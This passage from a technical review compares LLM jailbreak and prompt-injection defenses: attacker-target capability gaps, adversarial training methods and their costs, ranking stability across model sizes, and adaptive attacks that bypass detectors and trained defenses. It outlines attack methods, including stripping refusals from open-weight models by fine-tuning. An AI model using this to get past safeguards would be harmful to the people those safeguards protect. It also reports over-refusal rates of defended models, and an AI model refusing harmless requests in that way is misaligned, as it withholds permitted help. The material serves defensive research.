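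The researchers used 22 open-weight models as attackers, after removing their safety training so that they would not refuse. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four methods. In each method, the attacker writes persuasive or disguised versions of a harmful request, and in most of them it also revises its approach in response to the target's replies. For each pair, the attacker tried 50 requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

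To measure capability, they used MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often, almost in a straight line, and the success rate fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. The researchers defined the capability gap as

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

where a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For each target, they fitted a line to the log-odds of success. The median line across targets was

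ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79

Each unit of δ therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. The strongest attacker scored about 62%. This table applies the formula to that attacker and four hypothetical targets.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 62% | 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

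A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for closed reasoning models, which the researchers had left out of the fit. All of those models were more capable than every attacker, so the comparison covered only the lower end of the curve.

The three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. They suspect that Llama 2 resisted attacks because it refuses too much, and Llama 3 because of its adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The four exceptions suggest that intensive safety training can protect a model against a more capable attacker, although a model that refuses harmless requests is less useful.

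Capability may not fully explain why more capable targets are harder to jailbreak. The researchers gave every target the same safety instructions, taken from Llama 2, for a fair comparison, but more capable models probably follow such instructions better, which may account for part of the trend. The targets also differ in age and safety training, and newer models with better safety training tend to have higher test scores. A developer could also train a weak model specifically to jailbreak others, and its MMLU-Pro score would not reflect that skill, though the researchers note that attackers trained this way often do poorly against newer targets.

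### Attackers can upgrade too

The predicted ASR depends only on the difference between the attacker's and target's log-odds scores. If both scores rise by the same amount, the predicted ASR stays the same and neither side gains. The target gains only if its score rises by more than the attacker's.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast what would happen to an attacker who doesn't improve, a human red-teamer with an assumed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. By their formula, the red-teamer would succeed on about 30% of requests against a model that scores 90%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%. The researchers acknowledge that the forecast is shaky, because people learn from each other and reuse successful tricks on other requests.

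Attackers can also use better models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Panfilov and colleagues found that a short round of extra training on about 1,500 harmful examples could remove its refusals. The attacker also didn't need an expensive model to grade the attempts. Changing the grader hardly affected the success rate over 25 attempts, and mattered only when the attacker could use just the best-graded one.

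If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, the lag gives some protection to the newest closed models but none to older ones. Suppose, with invented scores, that a new closed model scores 90%, the best open-weight attacker scores 87%, and a company still runs a closed model from the previous year that scores 80%. The formula predicts an ASR of 21% against the new model and 53% against the old one. When the company deployed the old model, the best open-weight attacker might have scored 75%, which gives a predicted ASR of 22%, so the predicted ASR would have more than doubled without any change to the company's system.

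The scores are least informative when both models are close to the top of the test. The formula treats the gap between 97% and 98%, which is one question in a hundred, as larger than the gap between 80% and 85%. Using the formula for current frontier models would require a harder test and a newly fitted line.

The companies that train and release open-weight models pay for most of this improvement in attackers' skill. If a developer adversarially trains a model once and then leaves it in service, attackers keep improving while the model's training stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model appears.

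## Do defenses keep their order from 7-billion to 32-billion-parameter models?

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters with largely the same defenses and tested each model against the same seven kinds of attack. A version of their method, also called MixAT, ranked first on all four models. The other defenses changed order between smaller and larger models, and also between two models of almost the same size.

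### Five ways to train on attacks

MixAT and the four methods it competes with are all forms of adversarial training. Each one adjusts the model to lower a loss of roughly this form:

loss = log p(h | x̂) − log p(r | x̂) − log p(g | u)

x̂ is an altered harmful request, h is a harmful answer to it and r is a refusal, while u is an ordinary request and g is a good answer to it. Lowering the loss makes harmful answers less likely, and refusals and good answers more likely. Without the last term, a model could do well by refusing everything. The methods differ mainly in how they produce x̂.

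R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, searches for new GCG suffixes throughout training, which is slow.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids that search. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and CAT shifts those numbers in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. Each token's shift can be no longer than a fixed radius ε. Embeddings, unlike tokens, can change gradually, so ten gradient steps are enough to find a strong shift.

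The shifted embeddings usually match no real token, which means that the model trains against attacks nobody could type. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why this still helps. They studied a much simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from N examples in its input, M of which an attacker can alter by up to ρ each. After training with embedding shifts of up to ε, its error under attack is at most

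O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

The σᵢ measure how strongly the embedding stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. ε appears only in the denominator, so for a given embedding, a larger training radius lowers the bound on attacks made through real inputs. The result helps explain CAT's success, but it is an upper bound for a toy model and does not predict how robust a chat model of any size will be.

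Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the network's hidden-layer activations, either instead of its input embeddings or in addition to them. Its two versions, KL and SFT, differ in how they preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

PAP-AT trains a model to refuse harmful requests that another language model has rewritten, each using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Generating the rewrites costs less than a dollar per training run.

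MixAT paraphrases the requests in half of its training batches, on average, and then applies a CAT shift to every batch. Dékány and colleagues also tested MixAT+GCG, in which 10% of the examples start from a GCG suffix.

MixAT works better when it applies both paraphrases and shifts to the same example. Using paraphrases in some batches and shifts in others raised the at-least-one attack success rate (ASR) from 15% to 22.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 37.5% on Llama-3-8B. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of producing them during training, raised the rates to 25% and 55%.

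### What the training costs

Dékány and colleagues estimated the cost of each training run in dollars.

| Method | Training steps | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 192.0 | | | |
| CAT | 760 | 20.0 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 113.3 |
| LAT | 100 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 11.3 | |
| PAP-AT | 300 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| MixAT | 300 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 30.2 | 52.7 |
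| MixAT+GCG | 300 | 80.2 | 64.2 | 242.7 | |

(Empty cells are combinations without a cost estimate. The GPUs differ between cells, so small differences mean little.)

The costs are low because the researchers compressed each model to 4 bits per parameter and trained only small added matrices, not the original weights. Qwen2.5-32B has about 4.6 times as many parameters as Zephyr-7B. Training it costs 3.4 times as much with PAP-AT, 5.0 times as much with MixAT and 5.7 times as much with CAT, roughly in proportion to size. Adding GCG makes MixAT about eight times as expensive.

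Testing these defenses costs more than training them. The researchers calculated that running GCG attacks on all 240 suitable requests in HarmBench would take six days per model on one A100 graphics processor. At $1.50 per hour, the price implied by the R2D2 estimate, that is about $216, while training Zephyr-7B with MixAT on an A100 cost $11.20. They therefore used only 40 requests for the main comparison.

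### The ranking on four models

The table gives the at-least-one ASR in percent, with ranks in parentheses. The seven attacks are plain requests, GCG, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN, and three methods in which a language model rewords the request (PAP, PAIR and TAP). The CAT and LAT figures come from versions that Dékány and colleagues retrained with public code.

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
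|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| CAT | 67.5 (3) | 82.5 (5) | 92.5 (5) | 82.5 (2) |
| LAT-KL | 97.5 (5) | 67.5 (3) | 75.0 (3) | not tested |
| PAP-AT | 77.5 (4) | 70.0 (4) | 85.0 (4) | 100 (3) |
| MixAT | 15.0 (2) | 25.0 (2) | 15.0 (2) | 7.5 (1) |
| MixAT+GCG | 7.5 (1) | 15.0 (1) | 5.0 (1) | not tested |

Between Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, CAT falls from third to fifth and LAT-KL rises from fifth to third. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6·8/(5·24) = 0.6. The order is the same for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, so ρ = 1. The ranking therefore changes more between the 7B and 8B models than between the 8B and 14B models, even though the first two are much closer in size.

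A ρ of 0.6 is not strong evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 21 (about one in six) agree at least this well with any given order. The agreement also comes entirely from the two versions of MixAT. If we rank only CAT, LAT-KL and PAP-AT, the order on Llama-3-8B is the reverse of the order on Zephyr-7B (ρ = −1). A developer choosing among those three by their results on Zephyr-7B would have picked CAT, the worst of the three on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

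The comparison with the 32-billion-parameter model uses three methods. From Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT stays first but CAT and PAP-AT swap places, which gives a ρ of 0.5. The order on Qwen2.5-32B is the same as on Zephyr-7B, though a random order of three methods would match perfectly one time in six.

PAP-AT stopped working on the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. AutoDAN succeeded on 17.5% of requests against the undefended model and 55% against the PAP-AT version. GCG's success rate also rose, from 70% to 80%, and human-written jailbreaks succeeded on every request with or without the training. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAP-AT had cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 100% to 2.5%. Dékány and colleagues do not explain the failure. PAP-AT may need more than 300 steps on a larger model, although MixAT did well with 300. Alternatively, one training run may have gone wrong.

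### One attack at a time

The middle of the ranking changes less when we look at one attack at a time. Dékány and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so we can compare CAT and PAP-AT on six models. The table gives ASRs in percent.

| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, PAP-AT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, PAP-AT | At least one, CAT | At least one, PAP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 12.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
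| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 22.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 82.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.0 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.5 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 100 |

CAT resisted GCG better than PAP-AT did on all six models, while PAP-AT resisted PAIR better on all but the largest. Which defense has the lower at-least-one ASR on a given model therefore depends on whether CAT's weakness to PAIR or PAP-AT's weakness to GCG is greater, and small changes in either can reverse the order.

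Results on the four smallest models suggest that a model's origin affects how the defenses rank. CAT leads on both Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, while PAP-AT leads on both Llama models. But the defenses rank differently on the two Qwen2.5 models, so family does not determine the order either.

R2D2 and PAP-AT each train on one kind of attack, and both had an at-least-one ASR of 77.5% on Zephyr-7B, meaning that at least one of the tested attacks worked on 77.5% of requests. GCG never worked against R2D2, but PAP paraphrases worked on 65% of requests. Against PAP-AT, PAP paraphrases worked on 2.5% of requests and GCG on 55%.

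MixAT leads the combined ranking because it covers both weaknesses, but its place depends on the test including attacks that reword the request. Without PAP, PAIR and TAP, the average ASR over the other four attacks on Llama-3-8B is 3.1% for CAT and 5.6% for MixAT. CAT is also slightly ahead on Zephyr-7B (3.1% against 4.4%), while MixAT is slightly ahead on the two Qwen2.5 models.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) used those four kinds of attack in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. On Llama-3-8B, the released CAT model had an average ASR of 1.25% and the released MixAT model had 3.1%. A CAT model they retrained had 6.25%, so the order depended on which CAT model they used.

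### How much of the order is noise or tuning?

Each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points of ASR. LAT-KL beat PAP-AT on Llama-3-8B by one request. If that request had gone the other way, ρ would have been 0.7 between Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 0.9 between Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. At an ASR of 70%, the sampling error with 40 requests is about ±14 points, more than the gap between CAT and PAP-AT on the three smaller models in the main comparison. On Qwen2.5-32B, CAT and PAP-AT differed on seven requests, and CAT did better on all seven. A split that one-sided would arise by chance about one time in 64.

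Attack results also vary by chance. Three runs of the attacks on the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B gave at-least-one ASRs of 70%, 40% and 55%, while three runs on MixAT gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. Repeating the attacks could easily reorder CAT, LAT and PAP-AT, but none of them would match MixAT. Three MixAT training runs with different random seeds all gave 12.5%.

(Dékány and colleagues give MixAT's main result on Zephyr-7B as 12.5% in their text and 15% in their table. The lower figure matches a run without human-written jailbreaks, which is probably the source of the difference. It is again one request.)

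A more serious limit on the comparison is that MixAT's developers made most of their design choices on Zephyr-7B. Such choices can matter a lot. When they varied the share of paraphrases in the method that keeps paraphrases and shifts in separate batches, the at-least-one ASR ranged from 15% to 72.5%. The best setting matches MixAT's result in the main comparison, and the worst does worse than CAT.

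Compression also affects robustness. The default CAT model, trained and tested at 4 bits, had an at-least-one ASR of 67.5%. A CAT model trained and tested without compression had 90%, which is worse than PAP-AT at 4 bits. MixAT's ASR rose from 15% at 4 bits to 22.5% without compression.

The researchers ranked their own method against rivals they had trained themselves, and they had trouble training at least one. LAT-KL came last on Zephyr-7B, and its training also reduced the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, from 81% to 50%. The SFT version had a lower at-least-one ASR (52.5%), which would have put LAT third, but that version scored 22.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, below the 25% expected from guessing. On Llama-3-8B, the model released by LAT's developers had an at-least-one ASR of 40%, while the retrained version had 67.5%. LAT's low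 ranking may partly reflect how hard it is to train well.

The gaps between defenses also depend on the choice of requests. Dékány and colleagues repeated four of the attacks on Zephyr-7B with harmful requests from XSTest, another benchmark. Retrained CAT and PAP-AT were tied at 67.5% with the HarmBench requests, but with the XSTest requests CAT had 50% and PAP-AT had 15%. R2D2 went from 70% to 95%, no better than the undefended model, while MixAT stayed at 0%.

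XSTest also contains 250 harmless requests that sound alarming. The undefended models answered at least 98% of them. The MixAT models answered 74% on Zephyr-7B, 40% on Llama-3-8B, 40% on Qwen2.5-14B and 47% on Qwen2.5-32B, while the PAP-AT models answered 94%, 84%, 72% and 92%, in the same order. MixAT is much harder to jailbreak at every size, but it refuses more than half of these harmless requests on three of the four models. A developer who cannot accept that many false refusals might rank the methods differently.

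### Other defenses on models of similar size

Several other comparisons include only models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They can't measure the effect of a large increase in size, but they show how much defense rankings vary among models of similar size.

Zhang and colleagues developed WARDEN, which can be added to CAT, MixAT or another adversarial training method. Ordinary training averages the loss over all attacked examples, but WARDEN gives the hardest ones more weight. In its main form, each example's weight is proportional to

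exp(L / (λ + κ))

where L is the example's loss, κ is a small constant and λ adjusts during training. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, they receive 45% and 55% of the weight, close to an ordinary average. If λ + κ is 1, they receive 12% and 88%.

They also tested CAPO, a relative of CAT that keeps the model close to its original version and so doesn't need a set of ordinary requests. This table gives the average ASR over their four attacks, in percent. The WARDEN results are for the version that recalculates λ at every step.

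| Model | No defense | CAT | CAT with WARDEN | CAPO | CAPO with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 22.6 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 44.1 | 20.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The four defenses rank in the same order on Zephyr-7B and its parent, Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, CAPO moves from last to first, and the rank correlation (ρ) between Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B is −0.8. All three models have about 7 billion parameters, so size can't be the cause. Llama-2-7B was already hard to attack without any defense, and training that holds a model close to its original behavior probably works best when that behavior is already safe. Adding WARDEN helped in every pairing except CAPO on Llama-2-7B, where the attack success rate was already zero. Zhang and colleagues left larger models to future work.

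Fu and Wang compared CAT with their own variant, which also keeps the σᵢ in the bound above from differing too much. Averaged over six attacks, the ASR on Vicuna-7B was 7.6% for CAT and 10.9% for the variant, while on Llama-2-7B it was 12.4% for CAT and 5.7% for the variant. Vicuna-7B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the two models share an architecture and pretraining, and differences in their later chat training were enough to reverse the order.

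CAT also made some of these models much less useful. In a test that compares a model's answers with those of an older reference model, Mistral-7B won 91% of comparisons before CAT, 16% after it, and 29% with the variant. Vicuna-7B fell from 77% to 37% with CAT but only to 65% with the variant, which left it far more useful than CAT did but easier to attack.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, tested a different type of defense, which changes the model's internal activity while it answers and leaves the weights alone. Earlier work had found that refusing corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activity, so adding a vector in that direction makes refusal more likely. A fixed push also makes the model refuse harmless requests. AdaSteer therefore uses two vectors and adjusts their strength to each input:

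h′ = h + λᵣ·v_R + λ_c·v_H

h is the activity at one point in the network, v_R pushes toward refusal and v_H pushes toward compliance. λᵣ grows when the activity looks like that of harmful requests the model would answer, and λ_c grows when the input looks harmless. The researchers needed only 5 to 15 harmful requests that the model had answered, along with equal numbers of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, to find the directions. They then tuned the strengths on a separate set for each model.

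AdaSteer and six other defenses that need no training were tested against seven attacks. GPT-4o judged whether the model had refused. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, with ranks in parentheses.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer | 8.1 (1) | 8.3 (1) | 14.1 (1) |
| ROSE | 20.1 (2) | 55.0 (4) | 49.1 (4) |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4 (3) | 30.4 (2) | 58.4 (5) |
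| Surgical | 24.3 (4) | 60.0 (6) | 21.0 (2) |
| InferAligner | 28.1 (5) | 34.1 (3) | 29.3 (3) |
| CAST | 36.6 (6) | 58.0 (5) | 65.9 (6) |
| Self-CD | 45.0 (7) | 62.4 (7) | 68.4 (7) |

AdaSteer ranks first on every model and Self-CD ranks last. The other defenses move by up to four places, and the rank correlation ρ is 0.75 between Llama and Qwen, 0.71 between Llama and Gemma, and 0.54 between Qwen and Gemma. These values are close to the 0.6 between Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B in the MixAT comparison. In both comparisons, the researchers who ran the test also developed the top-ranked defense.

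Zhao and colleagues also tested AdaSteer on three sizes of Qwen2.5. It cut the average ASR from 76.1% to 19.7% at 3 billion parameters, from 58.6% to 8.3% at 7 billion, and from 40.4% to 6.3% at 14 billion. The odds of a successful attack fell by factors of about 13, 16 and 10, so the effect was similar at all three sizes. They ran none of the rival defenses on the 3-billion and 14-billion models, so the ranking at those sizes is unknown, and they tested no models above 14 billion parameters.

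In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, paraphrasing worked as a defense on Llama-3.1-8B but not on Mistral-7B. Each model paraphrased its own inputs, so the defense's strength depended on the model's skill at rewriting as well as on its safety training. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against a short list of forbidden patterns and 60% of the time against paraphrasing, a difference of only five successes across 20 prompts.

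### Choosing a test model by behavior

If neither size nor family reliably predicts which defense will work, a developer could look for a small test model that behaves like the target. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this idea on 82 models from 24 providers. They sent every model the same questions, used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, and measured the distance between two models as

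D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / √m

where μ₁ and μ₂ contain the models' average answer vectors and m is the number of questions. Two models are close if they tend to give similar answers, whoever built them.

The defense was one example of an attack followed by a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 development models, the researchers tried 220 such examples on 99 attacks and kept the one that worked best. They then applied these defenses to other models and measured how much the attack success rate fell. The table covers the 30 target models that shared a provider with at least one development model.

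| Source of the defense | Fall in ASR, keyword judge | Fall in ASR, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Development model with the most similar behavior | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Development model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

The advantage of similar behavior is only about one point with the better judge, though it is statistically significant with both. With the keyword judge, defenses from the same provider worked no better than those from a randomly chosen development model. A provider is also a broader category than a model family, since one company may offer several families from different years. Defenses reduced ASR steadily less as the distance between models grew (ρ = −0.88 with the keyword judge and −0.82 with the language-model judge).

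A few test models may be enough to cover many targets. On the 15 targets that received every defense, choosing among three representative development models achieved 93% of the benefit of choosing among all 23 when scored by the keyword judge, and 99% when scored by the language model judge. This suggests selecting test models that behave differently from one another. Three 7-billion-parameter models from different developers might provide more of that variety than three sizes of one family.

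Helm and colleagues tested only this type of defense, and it made development models answer far fewer harmless requests. The share they answered fell from 73% to 41% according to the keyword judge, and from 68% to 47% according to the language-model judge. With a development model's own best example, harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much as answers to harmless requests. Much of the "transfer" may therefore be a general tendency to refuse more, and adversarial training might not transfer in the same way.

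### Two training runs, two sets of weaknesses

Chance in pretraining also limits what a comparison of single models can show. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three random seeds per mixture. They gave every model the same safety training, once with each of two further seeds, producing 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers measured how often it failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

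| What the two models share | Correlation of rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but a different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Pretraining again with a different seed changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as changing the data did. This pattern also held for models with 150 and 300 million parameters. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds, compared with 67% of pairs where only the safety-training seed differed.

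The overall failure rate varied less than the set of prompts that succeeded. The 10% of prompts that worked best on each model succeeded 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run with the same data. An average over thousands of prompts is therefore a safer basis for ranking than the single best template or a set of 40 requests.

Chang and colleagues added no defenses, so what their results imply for defense rankings is an inference. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B come from separate pretraining runs, so their weaknesses would probably differ somewhat even if they were the same size. CAT and PAP-AT could have swapped places because of size, a failed PAP-AT training run or chance differences between pretraining runs. Separating these causes would take several pretraining runs at each size, and each extra run at 32 billion parameters would cost far more than the $53 that Dékány and colleagues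 spent on MixAT.

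## Do the rankings survive stronger attacks and better measurement?

Most of the defense rankings so far rely on automatic judges and on attacks not adapted to each defense, and changing either can change the order. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, attacked 12 published defenses with methods tuned to each one. Most of these defenses had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their developers' tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

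### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

For each defense, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work: gradient search, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, or human attackers.

| Defense | How it works | Aimed at | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
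| RPO | Optimized protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attack examples | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attack examples | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on attack examples | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
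| MELON | Second run without the user's request | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

(The other three are Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which are the two prompt-based defenses described earlier, and Data Sentinel, a detector that the attack bypassed every time.)

Meta SecAlign's attack success rate had been 2% on a benchmark's static attacks. MELON runs an agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from an injected instruction, so MELON flags it. Even an attacker who knew nothing about this check got past MELON on 76% of tasks.

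Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defenses. They followed each developer's own test procedure, so the benchmarks differ, and the attacks differ too. PIGuard's 71% comes from a detector that screens for hidden instructions, while the 100% for Circuit Breakers comes from a model given direct harmful requests.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people, because up to 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

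In the competition, how strong a defense looks also depends heavily on whether successful attacks are counted per submission or per challenge. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so few submissions worked that the share rounds to 0.0%, yet competitors beat every challenge.

### The same defenses on three models

One part of the study does allow a comparison, because the researchers tested seven defenses on the same 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and messaging work, using the same static attack and evolutionary search. The table gives ASRs in percent for three of the underlying models, with the static attack before the slash and the search after it.

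| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 35 / 100 | 0 / 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 25 / 100 | 0 / 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 31 / 94 | 0 / 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 1 / 61 | 0 / 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 35 / 99 | 0 / 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 33 / 82 | 0 / 56 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 23 / 95 | 0 / 71 |

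On Gemini, the static attack ranks the seven defenses in roughly the same order as the search (ρ = 0.74). On Llama, the two orders barely agree (ρ = 0.20). Model Armor is sixth under the static attack and second under the search, while Prompt Sandwiching drops from third to last. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack can't rank the defenses because they all score zero, as does the undefended model.

The defenses also rank differently on different models under the search. The rankings on Gemini and Llama are similar (ρ = 0.82), but the ranking on GPT-5 Mini barely correlates with either (ρ = −0.14 with Gemini and 0.13 with Llama). Spotlighting is the worst of the seven defenses on Gemini and the best on GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5 Mini's size, so it is unknown whether size contributes to the difference.

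Some of the disagreement is noise. With 80 tasks, an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% has a sampling error of about 11 points either way, and the researchers found that separate runs of the search vary a lot. They also expect that a larger budget would bring the ASR on GPT-5 Mini close to the others. PIGuard is the only defense that ranks first or second on all three models, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

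### When every score is near 0% or 100%

The GPT-5 Mini column is an example of a floor effect, in which the attack almost never works and so can't separate a good defense from a poor one. A ceiling effect is the opposite, in which the attack nearly always works.

Suppose an attack's odds of success are twice as high against defense B as against defense A on every model. On a small model, the ASRs are 30% for A and 46% for B. On a larger model, the odds are 100 times lower for both, and the ASRs are 0.4% and 0.9%. In a test with 200 requests, the expected numbers of successes are 60 and 92 on the small model, but only about one and two on the large one. The large-model test would rank A ahead of B just 57% of the time, and would otherwise show a tie or the wrong order.

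B is still half as good as A on the large model, but the attack has become too weak to measure the difference. Somebody comparing the two tests could easily report, wrongly, that the ranking breaks down as models grow or that all defenses work equally well at scale. A very strong attack can cause the opposite mistake. Its success rate might be between 98% and 100% against every defense on the small model but vary between defenses on the large one, as if defenses only began to work at scale.

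Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 jailbreak defenses using 19 attacks. In pilot runs, the attacks almost never succeeded against the best commercial models, so they tested the defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where differences between defenses would show. Three well-known role-play templates succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests against Vicuna and on 0% or 1% against Claude Sonnet 4, so on either model the order of the three depends on a handful of requests out of 100.

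Luo and Han found no single best defense, but one of their rankings carried over to newer models. Their three recommended combinations of filters and protective prompts cut the ASR by 97%, 95% and 87% on the two older models. In the same order, the cuts were 100%, 92% and 90% on GPT-5.4 Mini and 96.3%, 96.1% and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is weak evidence because the ranking has only three items. Luo and Han also chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that suit a particular defense.

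A tester can avoid attack success rates near 0% or 100% by adjusting the attack's strength to each model, much as Howe and colleagues did for each task. The tester can then compare only the order of the defenses between models.

### The order depends on the attack

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defenses against five static prompt injection attacks, with 420 tasks for each attack. Two of the defenses, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers that screen incoming text. The table gives their ASRs in percent.

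| Attack | PromptGuard, Qwen3-4B | PIGuard, Qwen3-4B | PromptGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | PIGuard, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgnorePrev | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| InjecAgent | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| ImportantMsgs | 20.0 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| ToolKnow | 31.2 | 4.3 | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| ChatInject | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

PromptGuard wins against three attacks and loses badly against the other two on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The order of all eight defenses is also nearly the same on the two models, with ρ = 0.92 under both IgnorePrev and ToolKnow. But the orders under IgnorePrev and ToolKnow on the same model are less alike, with ρ = 0.62 on Qwen and 0.36 on Llama. In this experiment the choice of attack affected the ranking more than the choice of model, although both models are small.

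Changing the jailbreak can reverse a ranking in the same way. In *Risk Under Pressure*, GCG worked better against the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B than against the ordinary one, but PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests to the safety-trained version and 98% of requests to the ordinary one.

### Training on fixed attacks and on fresh ones

Nasr and colleagues use research on image classifiers to explain why the trained defenses failed. Training on a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance teaches a model to resist little beyond those attacks. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks against the current model throughout training, and even then they resisted only the kind of attack the developers had searched for. Preparing attacks in advance also weakened MixAT.

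Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign all belong to the weaker kind, so we can infer little from their failure about methods such as MixAT, which Nasr and colleagues did not test. Searching for attacks during training does not guarantee robustness either. Data Sentinel's detector was trained against an attacker that adapted during training, but Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it by redefining the model's task.

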